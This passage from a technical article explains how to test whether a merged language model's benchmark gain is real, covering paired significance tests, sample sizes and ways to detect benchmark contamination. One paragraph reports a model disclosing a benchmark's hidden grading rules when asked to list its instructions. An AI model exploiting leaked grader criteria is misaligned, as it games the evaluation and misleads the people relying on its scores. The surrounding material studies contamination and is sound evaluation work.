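The second method is the Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for machine learning competitions. It releases a new score, rounded to a fixed step, only when a submission beats the best score so far by at least that step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a step of 1 point and a best score of 70, a merge that scores 70.6 leaves the display at 70, and one that scores 71.3 raises it to 71. A revised version of *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) explains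 that the guarantee depends on how long a description of the whole exchange needs to be. If the display can only rise from 70 to 80 in steps of 1, it can change at most ten times, however many merges the team submits, so most submissions reveal almost nothing about the hidden items.

That protection has a bigger drawback in merging than in an open competition, because a step of 1 point hides most of the differences between late merges and a step of 0.1 points reveals nearly all of them. Neither method can help a team that has already seen the raw scores. Both make more sense for a long automated search, where a program may submit hundreds of merges and the team wants to notice only large improvements.

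### Merges that exist because of the scores

The m-out-of-N bootstrap assumes that the scores didn't affect which candidates entered the pool. Xu and colleagues list adaptive submissions among the sources of bias that their method doesn't cover. The assumption holds when a team tries 100 weightings of one pair of checkpoints that it chose in advance, but it fails when the team first picks its five best checkpoints and then merges them, because different scores would have led to different merges.

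In the earlier example of ten merges made from the top five of 20 equally good checkpoints, the best score was about 1.1 points too high, with 0.69 coming from choosing among the merges and 0.43 from luck inherited from the checkpoints. Bootstrapping the ten merges can at best estimate the 0.69, because all ten share the inherited luck and it is part of their scores on the full set, which the bootstrap uses as the truth. Adding the 20 checkpoints to the table doesn't solve this, because a different five would have come first in many resamples, and nobody has built the merges of those five.

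A full correction repeats the procedure on every resample: rank the checkpoints on the drawn items, merge the top five in the same ten ways, score the new merges and find the winner. When checkpoints score well on the drawn items partly by luck, their merges tend to keep some of that advantage, so the winner's excess now includes it.

Ranking the checkpoints requires no new evaluation, because their answers are already in the table, and averaging weights takes little computation. Most of the computation goes to scoring the new merges, each of which has to answer all 1,000 items to give both its resample score and its full score. With 200 resamples, the correction could require scoring 2,000 more merges, about 67 times the 30 models scored in the original search.

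Twenty resamples would bring this down to about seven times. The correction would then have a standard error of about 0.3 points, mainly because some resamples are easier than others. The team can cancel much of this variation by subtracting the excess of a fixed baseline, such as the last checkpoint, on the same resample. If the baseline and the winner disagree on 10% of items, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, which is enough to distinguish a correction of 1.1 points from one of 0.7.

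There seems to be no published test of a full correction for merges. The nearest evidence comes from prompts. Zhang and colleagues reran a complete search 20 times using Qwen3-8B on the law questions, with four random seeds for each of five different samples of development items. They compared the random-pick rule from one search with the average performance of the prompts that all the searches returned. The difference was −0.34 points, with a 95% interval from −2.59 to 1.85. Extra seeds added little precision because there were only five independent samples of items.

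A full correction also requires a procedure that a program can repeat. If a researcher chose to try a 30:70 merge after looking at the scores, nobody can say what that researcher would have tried after seeing different scores. This is a practical reason to script the search, even when it has only a few steps.

If rerunning takes too much compute, the team can still estimate a rough range from the saved results. It can bootstrap the first stage separately by taking the top five checkpoints in each resample and averaging their excesses. In the example this gives about 0.86 points, so the total correction lies between 0.69 and 1.55 points, depending on how much of that excess carried over to the merges. A searched merge that leads a fixed-rule merge by 2 points on the selection set would keep some of its lead at either end of this range. A 1-point lead would remain only if little of the excess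 carried over.

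## Testing the chosen merge against a baseline

A team that has kept a confirmation set can use it to compare the winner with a baseline, meaning a model the team could have released without a search. The winner's score alone doesn't show which is better, even if it has been well corrected.

The team should name the baseline, either the last checkpoint or a fixed-rule merge, before it scores anything on the test items. If it uses both baselines, the chosen merge should have to beat both, because reporting only the more favourable comparison would be another selection by score.

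### Repaired and broken items

The merge repairs an item if the baseline gets it wrong and the merge gets it right. It breaks an item if the reverse happens. If it repairs b items and breaks c out of N, its gain in accuracy is (b − c)/N. Suppose the results on 1,000 unused items are:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merge right | 658 | 58 |
| Merge wrong | 42 | 242 |

The baseline scores 70.0% and the merge 71.6%, a gain of 1.6 points. Only the 100 discordant items count, and each is a coin flip if the models are equally good, so the test asks how often 100 flips give at least 58 heads. In general,

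p = P(X ≥ b), where X is the number of heads in b + c fair coin flips.

This is the exact one-sided version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Here p is 0.067, so two equally good models would produce a result at least this favourable to the merge about once in 15 trials. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the gain is not established. With 59 repairs and 41 breaks, p would have been 0.044. Since one item can change the conclusion, a team should publish b and c along with it.

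The exact test is slightly strict, and *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* reports that it has considerably less power than a variant called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In this example the mid-p value is 0.055, so the conclusion stays the same.

Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions would waste most of the information and, at about 70% accuracy, raise the standard error of the difference from 1 point to 2. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the paired test to check whether compression makes models less accurate. On 25,282 items, one compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.79 points lower than the original (p < 0.0001), and the marking changed on 9.0% of the items. Another compressed version changed the marking on 8.7% but scored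 0.04 points higher than the original. The number of changed answers is therefore a poor guide to which model is better. Even rerunning the original model, or serving it with different software or hardware, changed the marking on 1.3% to 2.8% of items.

### How many items a one-point gain requires

The required number of items depends on the size of the true gain, δ, and the discordant fraction, d. Rearranging the power formula that Kübler and colleagues give yields

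N ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × d / δ².

z_α is 1.645 for a 5% one-sided error rate, and z_β is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the gain. With d = 0.10 and δ = 0.01, N is 6.18 × 0.10 / 0.0001, or about 6,200 items, though the exact test needs slightly more.

| Discordant items | Items to detect 0.5 points | Items to detect 1 point | Items to detect 2 points | Gain detectable with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
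| 4% | 9,900 | 2,500 | 600 | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 24,700 | 6,200 | 1,500 | 2.5 points |
| 20% | 49,500 | 12,400 | 3,100 | 3.5 points |

The free program G*Power does a similar calculation. According to *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, the program requires the discordant share, the error rate, the desired power and the odds ratio, which is the ratio of repairs to breaks. A 1-point gain with 10% discordance means 5.5% repairs and 4.5% breaks, so the odds ratio is 1.22. A team can estimate the discordant share beforehand from its selection results.

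With 1,000 items and 10% discordance, a merge that is truly 1 point better will pass the test only about a quarter of the time, so failing is weak evidence that the merge is no better. Passing requires a measured lead of at least about 1.8 points, so the merges with a true gain of 1 point that do pass will show an average lead of about 2.3 points. This overestimate is another case of the winner's curse, even though nobody selected on these items.

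With 58 repairs and 42 breaks, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.4 to 3.6 points, so the merge is unlikely to be much worse than the baseline. Since it costs no more to run, that may be enough to justify releasing it. To make this a proper test, the team has to decide in advance how large a loss it would tolerate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also fixes its equivalence bounds in advance. With a limit of 1 point, the merge passes easily, and the team could report that it is at most 1 point worse than the baseline, but not that it is better.

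### Pooling benchmarks

Few single benchmarks have 6,200 unused items, but a suite may have that many in total. The simplest approach is to add up the repairs and breaks across all benchmarks and apply the same test. This gives every item equal weight, so the largest benchmarks affect the result most.

If the team cares about the plain average over T benchmarks, it should test that average instead. For models that are about equally good, the standard error of the difference is

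(1/T) × √(d₁/N₁ + d₂/N₂ + … + d_T/N_T).

Twelve benchmarks of 1,000 items each, with 10% discordance, give a standard error of 0.29 points, small enough to detect a gain of about 0.7 points with 80% power. Replacing one of the twelve with a 30-item test that has 20% discordance raises the smallest detectable gain to 1.8 points at the same power.

Wang suggests combining z-scores, where each z is the difference on a benchmark divided by its standard error. Adding the z-scores and dividing by √T, where T is the number of benchmarks, gives each benchmark equal weight as evidence. If a merge is one standard error ahead on each of four benchmarks, each result is weak evidence alone, but the combined z is 4/√4 = 2 and p is 0.023. The combined z helps decide whether there is a gain, but it doesn't measure the gain's size in points.

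The team has to choose one of these methods before seeing the results, because they can lead to different conclusions. Kübler and colleagues tried three methods on each compressed model. For one version of the 8-billion-parameter model, the pooled count gave p = 0.21, while Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks, gave p = 0.013. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below the threshold, which can raise the false alarm rate to up to three times the nominal level. That may be acceptable for warning that a model has been damaged, but it is too lenient for claiming that one has improved.

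Fisher's method can also give a low combined p-value when only one benchmark has changed, so the pooled count or the suite average is better suited to testing a merge's overall gain. Kübler and colleagues' third method, which looks for the most significant drop on any single benchmark, can then check whether the merge did worse on any of them despite the overall gain.

Related items have to stay together in these tests too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases, and a team can treat translations of a question the same way.

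### Sampling each answer several times

Averaging several answers per item reduces the discordance caused by random variation in the answers. Suppose 0.08 of the 0.10 in the sample-size formula comes from this variation and 0.02 from real differences between the models on particular questions. Averaging eight answers per item cuts the 0.08 to 0.01, for a total of 0.03. The team then needs about 1,900 items instead of 6,200 to detect a gain of 1 point, or can detect a gain of 1.4 points with the 1,000 items it has.

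Wang gives a similar estimate for HumanEval's 164 problems. For typical pairs of models with about 50% accuracy, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired comparison with averaged answers.

Averaged scores are fractions, so McNemar's test no longer applies. If the baseline solves an item in three of eight attempts and the merge in five, the difference on that item is 0.25. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for such scores. The test swaps the two models' scores on each item with probability one half, then recalculates the overall difference. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one.

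A merge can also raise the average score by answering more consistently, without solving any new questions. Wang gives the example of two models that solve every question, one in 60% of attempts and the other in 90%. Taking the most common of many answers would bring both close to 100%. Because weight averaging tends to make answers more stable, part of a merge's gain may come from consistency. That part helps someone who asks each question once, but it would shrink or disappear for someone who already takes a majority vote.

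### Reusing the items that picked the incumbent

Testing on fresh items takes more compute because the team has to run both models on them. On the selection set, the team already has the baseline's answers and only needs to run the new model. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that reusing the selection set can be safe if the baseline was the model selected on it.

A team might pick the best of several models by their scores on a set of items, train it further, and then test whether the update helped. If the test uses the same items, any luck that raised the original model's score will make the update look less helpful than it was.

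Their proof looks at the discordant items. If the update repairs an item, the incumbent had got it wrong, which counted against it in the selection. If the update breaks an item, the incumbent had got it right, which helped it win. Knowing that the incumbent won therefore makes repairs less likely, and the one-sided McNemar test wrongly approves an update at most 5% of the time. The models' mistakes may be correlated in any way, but the guarantee has several conditions:

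- The items are independent draws from one population, and any fresh items added to the test come from the same population.
- Every answer is either right or wrong, under the same scoring rule in the selection and the test.
- The incumbent had the most correct answers on the reused items, with ties broken by a rule fixed in advance.
- The data, settings and random seeds of the update did not depend on the results on those items.

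Chen and Li tested the method on 224 cohorts, each consisting of a selected model and one update to it. The tasks were sorting bank customers' messages by intent and inflecting Finnish and Turkish words. For 112 of the cohorts, they mixed useful updates with ones designed to cause forgetting or overfitting. They fixed the analysis before seeing the test results. The other 112 came from earlier experiments in which every update had improved the model. The table compares their method, which adds fresh items when the budget allows, with a test on fresh items alone. Both had the same budget for new answers.

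| | Bank messages (48 cohorts) | Inflection, mixed updates (64) | Inflection, earlier experiments (112) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful updates accepted with reuse | 22 of 24 | 26 of 32 | 99 of 112 |
| Useful updates accepted with fresh items only | 21 of 24 | 28 of 32 | 86 of 112 |
| Updates designed to harm, accepted with reuse | 0 of 24 | 1 of 32 | – |
| Updates designed to harm, accepted with fresh items only | 0 of 24 | 0 of 32 | – |
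| Difference in final accuracy (reuse minus fresh, points) | +0.23 | −0.22 | +1.03 |

The one "harmful" update the method accepted raised accuracy by 1.9 points on separate test items. Testing was clearly worthwhile on the bank messages, where final accuracy was 79.0% with reuse, compared with 73.6% if the team never updated and 62.2% if it always did.

The advantage of reuse over fresh items is less certain. In the two mixed experiments, the confidence intervals for the difference include zero. In the earlier experiments, the interval runs from 0.31 to 1.75 points, but Chen and Li made that comparison after the fact. Reuse allowed up to twice as many comparisons for the same budget, but it understated the updates' gains by 1.1 to 1.8 points on average in the main groups of cohorts. It is therefore most useful when the budget is small and gains are moderate, because large gains pass with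 either method and a 1-point gain could disappear entirely under reuse.

### Why a searched merge loses this protection

A searched merge breaks the last condition because its ingredients or weights depend on scores on the selection set. Luck therefore inflates its score as well as the incumbent's. These two effects bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the theorem doesn't establish which is larger.

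Chen and Li give a small example where the guarantee fails. Two updates are exactly as good as the incumbent, and the team tests whichever scores higher on the 19 reused items. The test wrongly approves that update 5.3% of the time, compared with 2.8% if the team had chosen either update in advance.

The error rate can be much higher with more candidates. Suppose ten merges are as good as the last checkpoint, disagree with it on 10% of 1,000 items and disagree with one another on 4%. If the team tests the highest-scoring merge on the same items it used to choose it, the chance of a false success is about 15% by a normal approximation. If the merges also inherited 0.43 points of luck from their checkpoints, as in the earlier example, the chance would be more than a quarter. Comparing the merge with the last checkpoint doesn't cancel this bias, because the last checkpoint wasn't chosen for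 a high score.

A fixed-rule merge does meet the condition. A team that wrote down "average the last six checkpoints" before scoring anything could test that merge on the selection items against the incumbent, the checkpoint that won on those items. The proof requires that the incumbent won on the number of correct answers, so it doesn't cover one picked by bits per byte, by average rank, or partly on other considerations, as Soofi S's was. A searched merge needs unused items whichever baseline the team chooses.

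### Reporting a first place that is not secure

In *PAN 2*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) report with unusual care how they chose among merges. PAN 2 generates video to simulate what happens when someone acts in the physical world. Its released video model is a weighted average of one checkpoint from before a final stage of reward-based training (70%) and one from that stage (30%). To compare it with two equal-weight merges, the developers showed pairs of videos to 15 reviewers and converted their 571 judgments into Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess.

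| Merge | Rating | Released merge's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Released merge | 1,015 | – |
| Equal average of three checkpoints | 998 | 18 (−34 to 91) |
| Equal average of four checkpoints | 987 | 28 (−43 to 129) |

An 18-point lead on the usual Elo scale means reviewers would prefer the released merge about 52.5% of the time. Both intervals include zero, and the developers write that the study "does not resolve a preference" between the models. When they repeated the analysis on a subset with matched reviewers and cases, the order of the merges changed.

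When the developers resampled the reviewers, the released merge came first in 69% of the simulations. They warn that 69% isn't the probability that the released merge is the best of the three. The simulation error is only half a percentage point, but running more simulations can't make up for having few reviewers.

Releasing the top-ranked merge was reasonable, since the team had to release something and had no evidence that another merge was better. But in the main text they report only that reviewers rated it highest, and the intervals are in the supplement. Adding a phrase such as "not clearly ahead of the alternatives" would have prevented a misunderstanding.

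### These weights or this recipe

A paired test with a low p-value shows that one particular set of weights is better than another on questions of this kind, but not that the recipe that produced the weights would beat the baseline again in another training run. The checkpoints would be different, and the search might select a different merge.

Wang compared pairs of models trained with different random seeds but otherwise identically. On the question-answering benchmark nq, more pairs differed significantly than random sampling of questions would explain. The test correctly detected real differences, but neither model in a pair had a better training recipe. On HellaSwag, fewer pairs differed significantly than expected, so the problem depends on the benchmark.

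The PAN 2 paper reports a narrow interval that leaves out variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained one model with each of several ways of describing the training videos. The best method's validation loss was 0.00228 lower than the runner-up's, with a 95% interval from 0.00225 to 0.00231. They state that the interval covers only random variation in the evaluation and depends on the one training run for each method. A second pair of runs could easily give a difference outside that interval.

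To test a merging recipe, a team has to repeat the training, build both the searched merge and the fixed-rule merge from each run, and treat the difference between their scores as one observation. Suppose the searched merge leads by 1.6, 0.3, −0.4, 1.1 and 0.6 points in five runs. The mean lead is 0.64 points with a standard error of 0.34, so t is 1.87, short of the 2.13 needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test. A team that had made only the first run would have seen a lead of 1.6 points and could not have estimated how much the lead varies between runs, however many test items it used. The benchmark still has to be large, because luck in the choice of questions can shift all five leads in the same direction.

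Few teams can afford to repeat a full pre-training run five times. The alternatives are to repeat the run with smaller models or to train several branches from a shared late checkpoint, though branches leave out any variation from earlier in training. A team needs the repeats if it wants to recommend its search procedure to others, but not if it is only deciding which weights to release, because its users will run only those weights.

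## Checking that the gain is not contamination

A merge can score higher than the baseline on items that weren't used to select it, without being a better model, if those items were in its training data. Holding back half of a public benchmark keeps that half out of the selection, but it may already be in training data that the team collected months earlier.

When benchmark items have leaked into the annealing data, a team that picks checkpoints by score tends to pick the most contaminated ones, because each later checkpoint has seen more of the leaked items and scores higher on them. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items leaked. An early and a late checkpoint both answer 60% of the other 700 correctly, but on the leaked items the early one gets 60% right and the late one 80%. The late checkpoint leads by 6 points overall. It also leads by about 6 points on a random half of the benchmark,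 since about 150 of those 500 items leaked. If the two checkpoints disagree on 10% of the 500, the late one is right on 40 and wrong on 10, and the exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.00001. The scores do differ, but only because the late checkpoint has learned the leaked answers.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), an NVIDIA report on two newer models, points out that contamination can also lead to a worse final model, because developers use the same benchmarks to monitor training and select checkpoints. In the example, the late checkpoint would still be chosen even if it were really 2 points worse. Merging doesn't solve this, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between checkpoints, and all the late ones have learned from the same leaked items.

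### How GPQA got into the training data of Soofi S

The paraphrased GPQA questions reached Soofi S through the QA-base dataset, which made up only about 0.05% of the annealing pool, or 3.3 billion tokens. The script that built QA-base selected data labeled "train", the default label on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. GPQA consists only of a test set, which had that label.

The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, which is 22 more correct answers out of 198. Droste and colleagues were following benchmark scores throughout and would have investigated a sudden jump on one test, but there was no break where the leaked questions entered the data. They concluded that a small amount of paraphrased test material inflates scores slowly, in a way that looks just like learning. They also say they never regarded this monitoring as a defence against contamination.

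Outside readers found the leak shortly after the release. The team then audited the rest of QA-base and found that the same mistake had added three other tests (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks), though it had not reported results on any of them. The team removed GPQA-Diamond and its German version from all tables and figures, recalculated every model's English and German averages without GPQA, and released a corrected dataset.

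It also withdrew the held-out suites from the first version of its report because they contained GPQA. A benchmark left out of selection can still be in the training data, so a transfer set needs the same checks as a selection set.

The leak probably distorted the absolute score more than it distorted any comparison among the last checkpoints. The developers shuffled the annealing data evenly, so a checkpoint from the start of the constant low-rate stage had already seen about three quarters of the leaked text that the final checkpoint saw. The 22 merges, all from late in annealing, would have had similar exposure. A comparison with a checkpoint from before annealing would be much less fair.

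The team now checks every split against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, which addresses the cause of the leak. It also searches the final training mixture for text that overlaps with its evaluation suite, but that search might have missed much of this leak.

### Searching the training data

An overlap search breaks each test item into runs of consecutive words (n-grams) and looks for them in the training data. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes using one to screen 4,500 problems from the MATH benchmark and build a validation set for choosing checkpoints. The researchers discarded 1,304 problems, mostly because at least half of a problem's 13-word runs appeared in the training data or in one of their six test benchmarks. All but 20 of the discarded problems overlapped with the training data. The researchers sampled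 500 of the remaining problems for validation and did not use test results to choose checkpoints.

This kind of search misses reworded questions. For example, "A train covers 120 miles in two hours; what is its average speed?" and "How fast is a train going on average if it takes two hours to travel 120 miles?" share no run of more than two words. A German translation would share almost no words with either.

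NVIDIA's method for Nemotron 3.5 therefore adds two steps. A second search compares the meaning of texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A language model then reads each suspicious pair and decides whether the training sample gives away the test question. To test the method, NVIDIA created more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from GPQA-Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.1, including translations and paraphrases, and mixed them with a similar number of harmless samples. The language model caught 79.1% of the altered GPQA questions and 87.5% of the altered Terminal-Bench questions, and wrongly flagged only one harmless sample.

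That is much better than matching words, but it still misses some copies. If a question is in the data in both English and German, and the search has an independent 79% chance of finding each version, it misses at least one 37% of the time. In NVIDIA's own post-training data, the search removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total. The removed samples matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks it checked.

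*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) notes that training data may come to resemble a benchmark without a leak, for instance because two people independently wrote similar exercises. The score is then still a poor guide to how the model does on unfamiliar problems. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a model for industrial purchasing whose developers used a benchmark both to evaluate it and to guide their data work. They removed exact matches but acknowledged that their filter could miss paraphrases, so they sensibly call the benchmark a development diagnostic and not a blind test.

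Finding an overlap also doesn't show how much it raised the score. The most direct way to find out is to train twice, with and without the contaminated data. *Olmo 3* reports this comparison for two annealing runs of 100 billion tokens. Removing the contamination substantially lowered some scores, including those on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD. But scores on a set of programming problems stayed near zero either way, and in another comparison a complete leak of GSM8K brought no improvement. The lower scores may partly come from losing legitimate practice material, because the developers also removed the benchmarks' official training questions, more than 60,000 of them for DROP.

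### Letting the model continue the test

A team can also look for leaked items in what the model writes. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. One copied the misspelling "examble" from a HumanEval problem. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any options or context, and the reference answer all matched the original apart from capitals and spacing.

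The worst case was Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. When the researchers recalculated its scores with every leaked item marked wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models. The last column here follows from their figures.

| Benchmark | Items the model wrote out | Original score | Score with those items marked wrong | Accuracy on the remaining items |
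|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86% |

Marking leaked items wrong is very harsh, because the model might have solved many of them anyway. It did nearly as well on the items it hadn't recited word for word. It may be able to solve these problems, or it may have learned the remaining items too without reciting them. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, so the recalculated average is not an estimate of the model's true ability.

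If a model can recite a test, that is strong evidence that the test leaked into its training data. Failure to recite it is only weak evidence of a clean model, because a model trained on paraphrases, as Soofi S was, could do better on GPQA without ever reproducing the original wording. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because all the frontier models it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. An audit of tasks that models often failed had also found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

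### New, dated and private questions

A model can't memorise questions it couldn't have seen. One way to ensure this is to write a twin, a new test that copies an existing benchmark's topics, format and difficulty. The best-known early example is GSM1k (2024), a set of grade-school maths problems modelled on GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while many of the strongest showed little or no drop. A twin of GSM8K would be less informative today because most strong models score near the maximum on both.

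DeepSWE is a newer example in programming. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes it as 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch and never submitted to the software projects involved. This guards against contamination in models whose training data predate the benchmark. The protection weakens once people publish the tasks and solutions, so a team needs to know when a twin became public as well as who wrote it.

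Dated tests rely on the same principle but use questions that people write anyway, such as contest problems or reports of new software bugs. The team scores the model only on questions that appeared after its training data ended. For a merged model, the cutoff is the latest date in any ingredient's training data. A dated test becomes less useful as newer models train on more recent data, unless it keeps adding questions. The last public update to LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems, covered July to September 2025. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live as still adding tasks. The LiveCodeBench problems in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 evaluation date from August 2024 to May 2025, so their dates alone do little to rule out contamination in a model released in October 2026.

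Recent questions are also scarce and may differ in difficulty from older ones. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of human-written puzzles, compares nine models' accuracy by the puzzles' posting date. Only 56 puzzles were recent enough to count as new, so each model's score on them had a standard error of about 7 points. Only the three largest drops in accuracy from older to new puzzles exceeded twice their standard error, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had seen the older puzzles or the new ones were harder. Three of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5, had training data extending to June 2026, so the 56 puzzles may not have been new to them. Comparing a merge with its baseline on the same 56 puzzles would remove the difference in difficulty, but if exactly one of the two models were right on 10% of the puzzles, the difference between their scores would still have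 a standard error of 4.2 points.

Private tests stay useful longer because nobody publishes the questions. A team that writes a few hundred questions and scores its merges on its own computers is well protected against leaks. A private leaderboard requires more trust because outsiders can't check the questions for errors or for similarity to some developer's data. Repeated submissions also gradually reveal what scores well. Private tests have less influence if readers look at other scores. Hugging Face added private recordings to its speech-recognition leaderboard in May 2026, but *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* explains that the default average still uses only public datasets.

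A test may also be less private than it seems. Terminal-Bench 4.0 hides its grading rules from the agents that take it. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the grader checks four vocal ranges that the instructions don't mention. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave all four ranges when asked to list its instructions. An automatic judge also found signs of hidden rules in the model's ordinary attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the previous model, Kimi K3. Some of these may be good guesses, since choral ranges are fairly standard, but the increase between models is harder to explain that way.

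### Rewording and renumbering

Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. If a model has memorised the published wording, it should do better on that wording than on a paraphrase. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tested this on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. For models trained on the original test items, the score gap between original and reworded questions was 18.7 points larger than for a clean model. The check flagged 75% of these contaminated models and neither of the two models trained only on legitimate training questions.

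The rewording test flagged none of the models trained on paraphrased test items, because they scored higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, the opposite of the gap the test looks for. Comparing their scores on the paraphrases and on newly written questions revealed the contamination, with a difference of 33.4 points. A rewording test might therefore have missed the Soofi S leak, which consisted of paraphrases. A newly written set of questions matched to GPQA would have had a better chance of detecting it.

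Rewording questions can also change their difficulty. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions, as large a gap as deliberate contamination produced elsewhere. Without a clean model for comparison, a team would have mistaken this drop for contamination.

Xiao and Cheng also looked at 47 public models, most from 2023 and 2024. The models ranked almost identically on the reworded and original questions, with a correlation of 0.997. Leaks that all models share raise every score without changing the order. This is some reassurance for a team comparing merges from one short window, but not for a team comparing early with late checkpoints, or models from runs with different data.

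For mathematics, a program can change the numbers as well as the words. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each problem into a question template, a generator of valid numbers and a program that calculates the answer. A problem about giving away 2 of 5 apples becomes one about giving away k of n. They scored 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the original problems and on new versions.

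| Benchmark | Original problems | Fresh versions | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely circulated) | 94.9 | 95.2 | +0.4 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less circulated) | 58.3 | 57.3 | −1.0 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely circulated) | 79.2 | 72.1 | −7.1 |
| AIME 2024 (the same, for a year longer) | 84.5 | 70.3 | −14.2 |

All 16 models did worse on the fresh AIME problems in both years. The method hardly changed scores on the other two benchmarks, so rewriting alone doesn't make problems harder in general, and Cheng and colleagues attribute the AIME drops to familiarity. They got the same pattern when two other language models wrote the templates. Some models lost more than others. GLM-4.6, for example, fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on AIME 2024.

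The result is a convincing sign of familiarity, but each AIME year has only 30 problems, and the published confidence interval for the 2024 drop, 11.4 to 17.0 points, covers variation between models and not the choice of problems. Familiarity is also broader than contamination, since a model may have learned a standard solution from discussions of a problem and then applied it to numbers for which it no longer works. A team can afford to run this check on its own selection set, since the templates for all 1,319 GSM8K problems cost about $100. The check works only where a program can calculate the answer.

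Scores show similar drops on altered programming tasks. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may be harder, and the comparison has no control like Beyond-AIME, so it doesn't show how much of the 13 to 16 points comes from familiarity with the originals.

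### Speech models that reproduce errors in the answer key

An August 2026 study by the voice company Hume AI, presented jointly with Hugging Face, used mistakes in a benchmark as evidence. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open speech-to-text models, mainly on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts contain many errors, which a model that follows the audio should not repeat.

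The researchers found likely errors in the reference by looking for places where four accurate models all disagreed with it in the same way. This gave 1,113 corrections. In the part they checked against human annotations, 93% of the corrections also appeared in the annotations. They then counted how often each of the 11 models reproduced the faulty reference. The six models with the lowest word error rates (5.4 to 5.8%) reproduced 18 to 30% of the errors, while all the models with rates of 6.5% or more reproduced 10% or less.

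These errors are common enough to matter for the ranking. The corrections affect roughly 3% of the reference words, so reproducing 30% of the errors instead of 10% would lower a model's measured word error rate by roughly 0.6 points, nearly the whole gap between 5.8% and 6.5%.

*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird) describes a clip that includes the words "Thank you, Mr President". The first two words are missing from the reference transcript, and more than half of the models (six of 11) left them out as well. Only one did so when the researchers played the same sentence in a synthetic copy of another speaker's voice, taken from a parliamentary recording made after the models were trained. The models can evidently transcribe the words, but something in the original recording leads them to follow the reference transcript.

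Two other tests looked for the same behaviour:

- **Silenced numbers.** The researchers removed spoken numbers from the audio. On LibriSpeech, a benchmark of audiobook readings, some of the strongest models still supplied the right number 30 to 40% of the time. Several did so less often on fresh recordings. The comparison is necessary because the surrounding words can make some numbers easier to guess.
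- **Spelling.** LibriSpeech sometimes writes "anyone" and sometimes "any one", which sound the same. Eight of the 11 models matched the benchmark's choice more often than chance. Six did so for "Mr" and "Mister", which differ between the two benchmarks.

The cause is still unknown, but Lebryk and colleagues list selecting models by benchmark score, leaked data and memorisation as possible causes. About 40% of the speakers in the VoxPopuli test also appear in the public training set, but the most affected models reproduced transcription errors no more often for those speakers (22%) than for the others (26%). Whatever the cause, splitting the VoxPopuli test in half would not have revealed the problem, because both halves have the same kinds of recordings and transcription errors. Hugging Face's leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab that reports the results of the error and spelling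 tests.

### When the new test is harder

Even without contamination, a model may score lower on a new test because the questions are harder, as they probably were when Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet. Carefully matching the old test's topics and format helps, but it doesn't guarantee equal difficulty.

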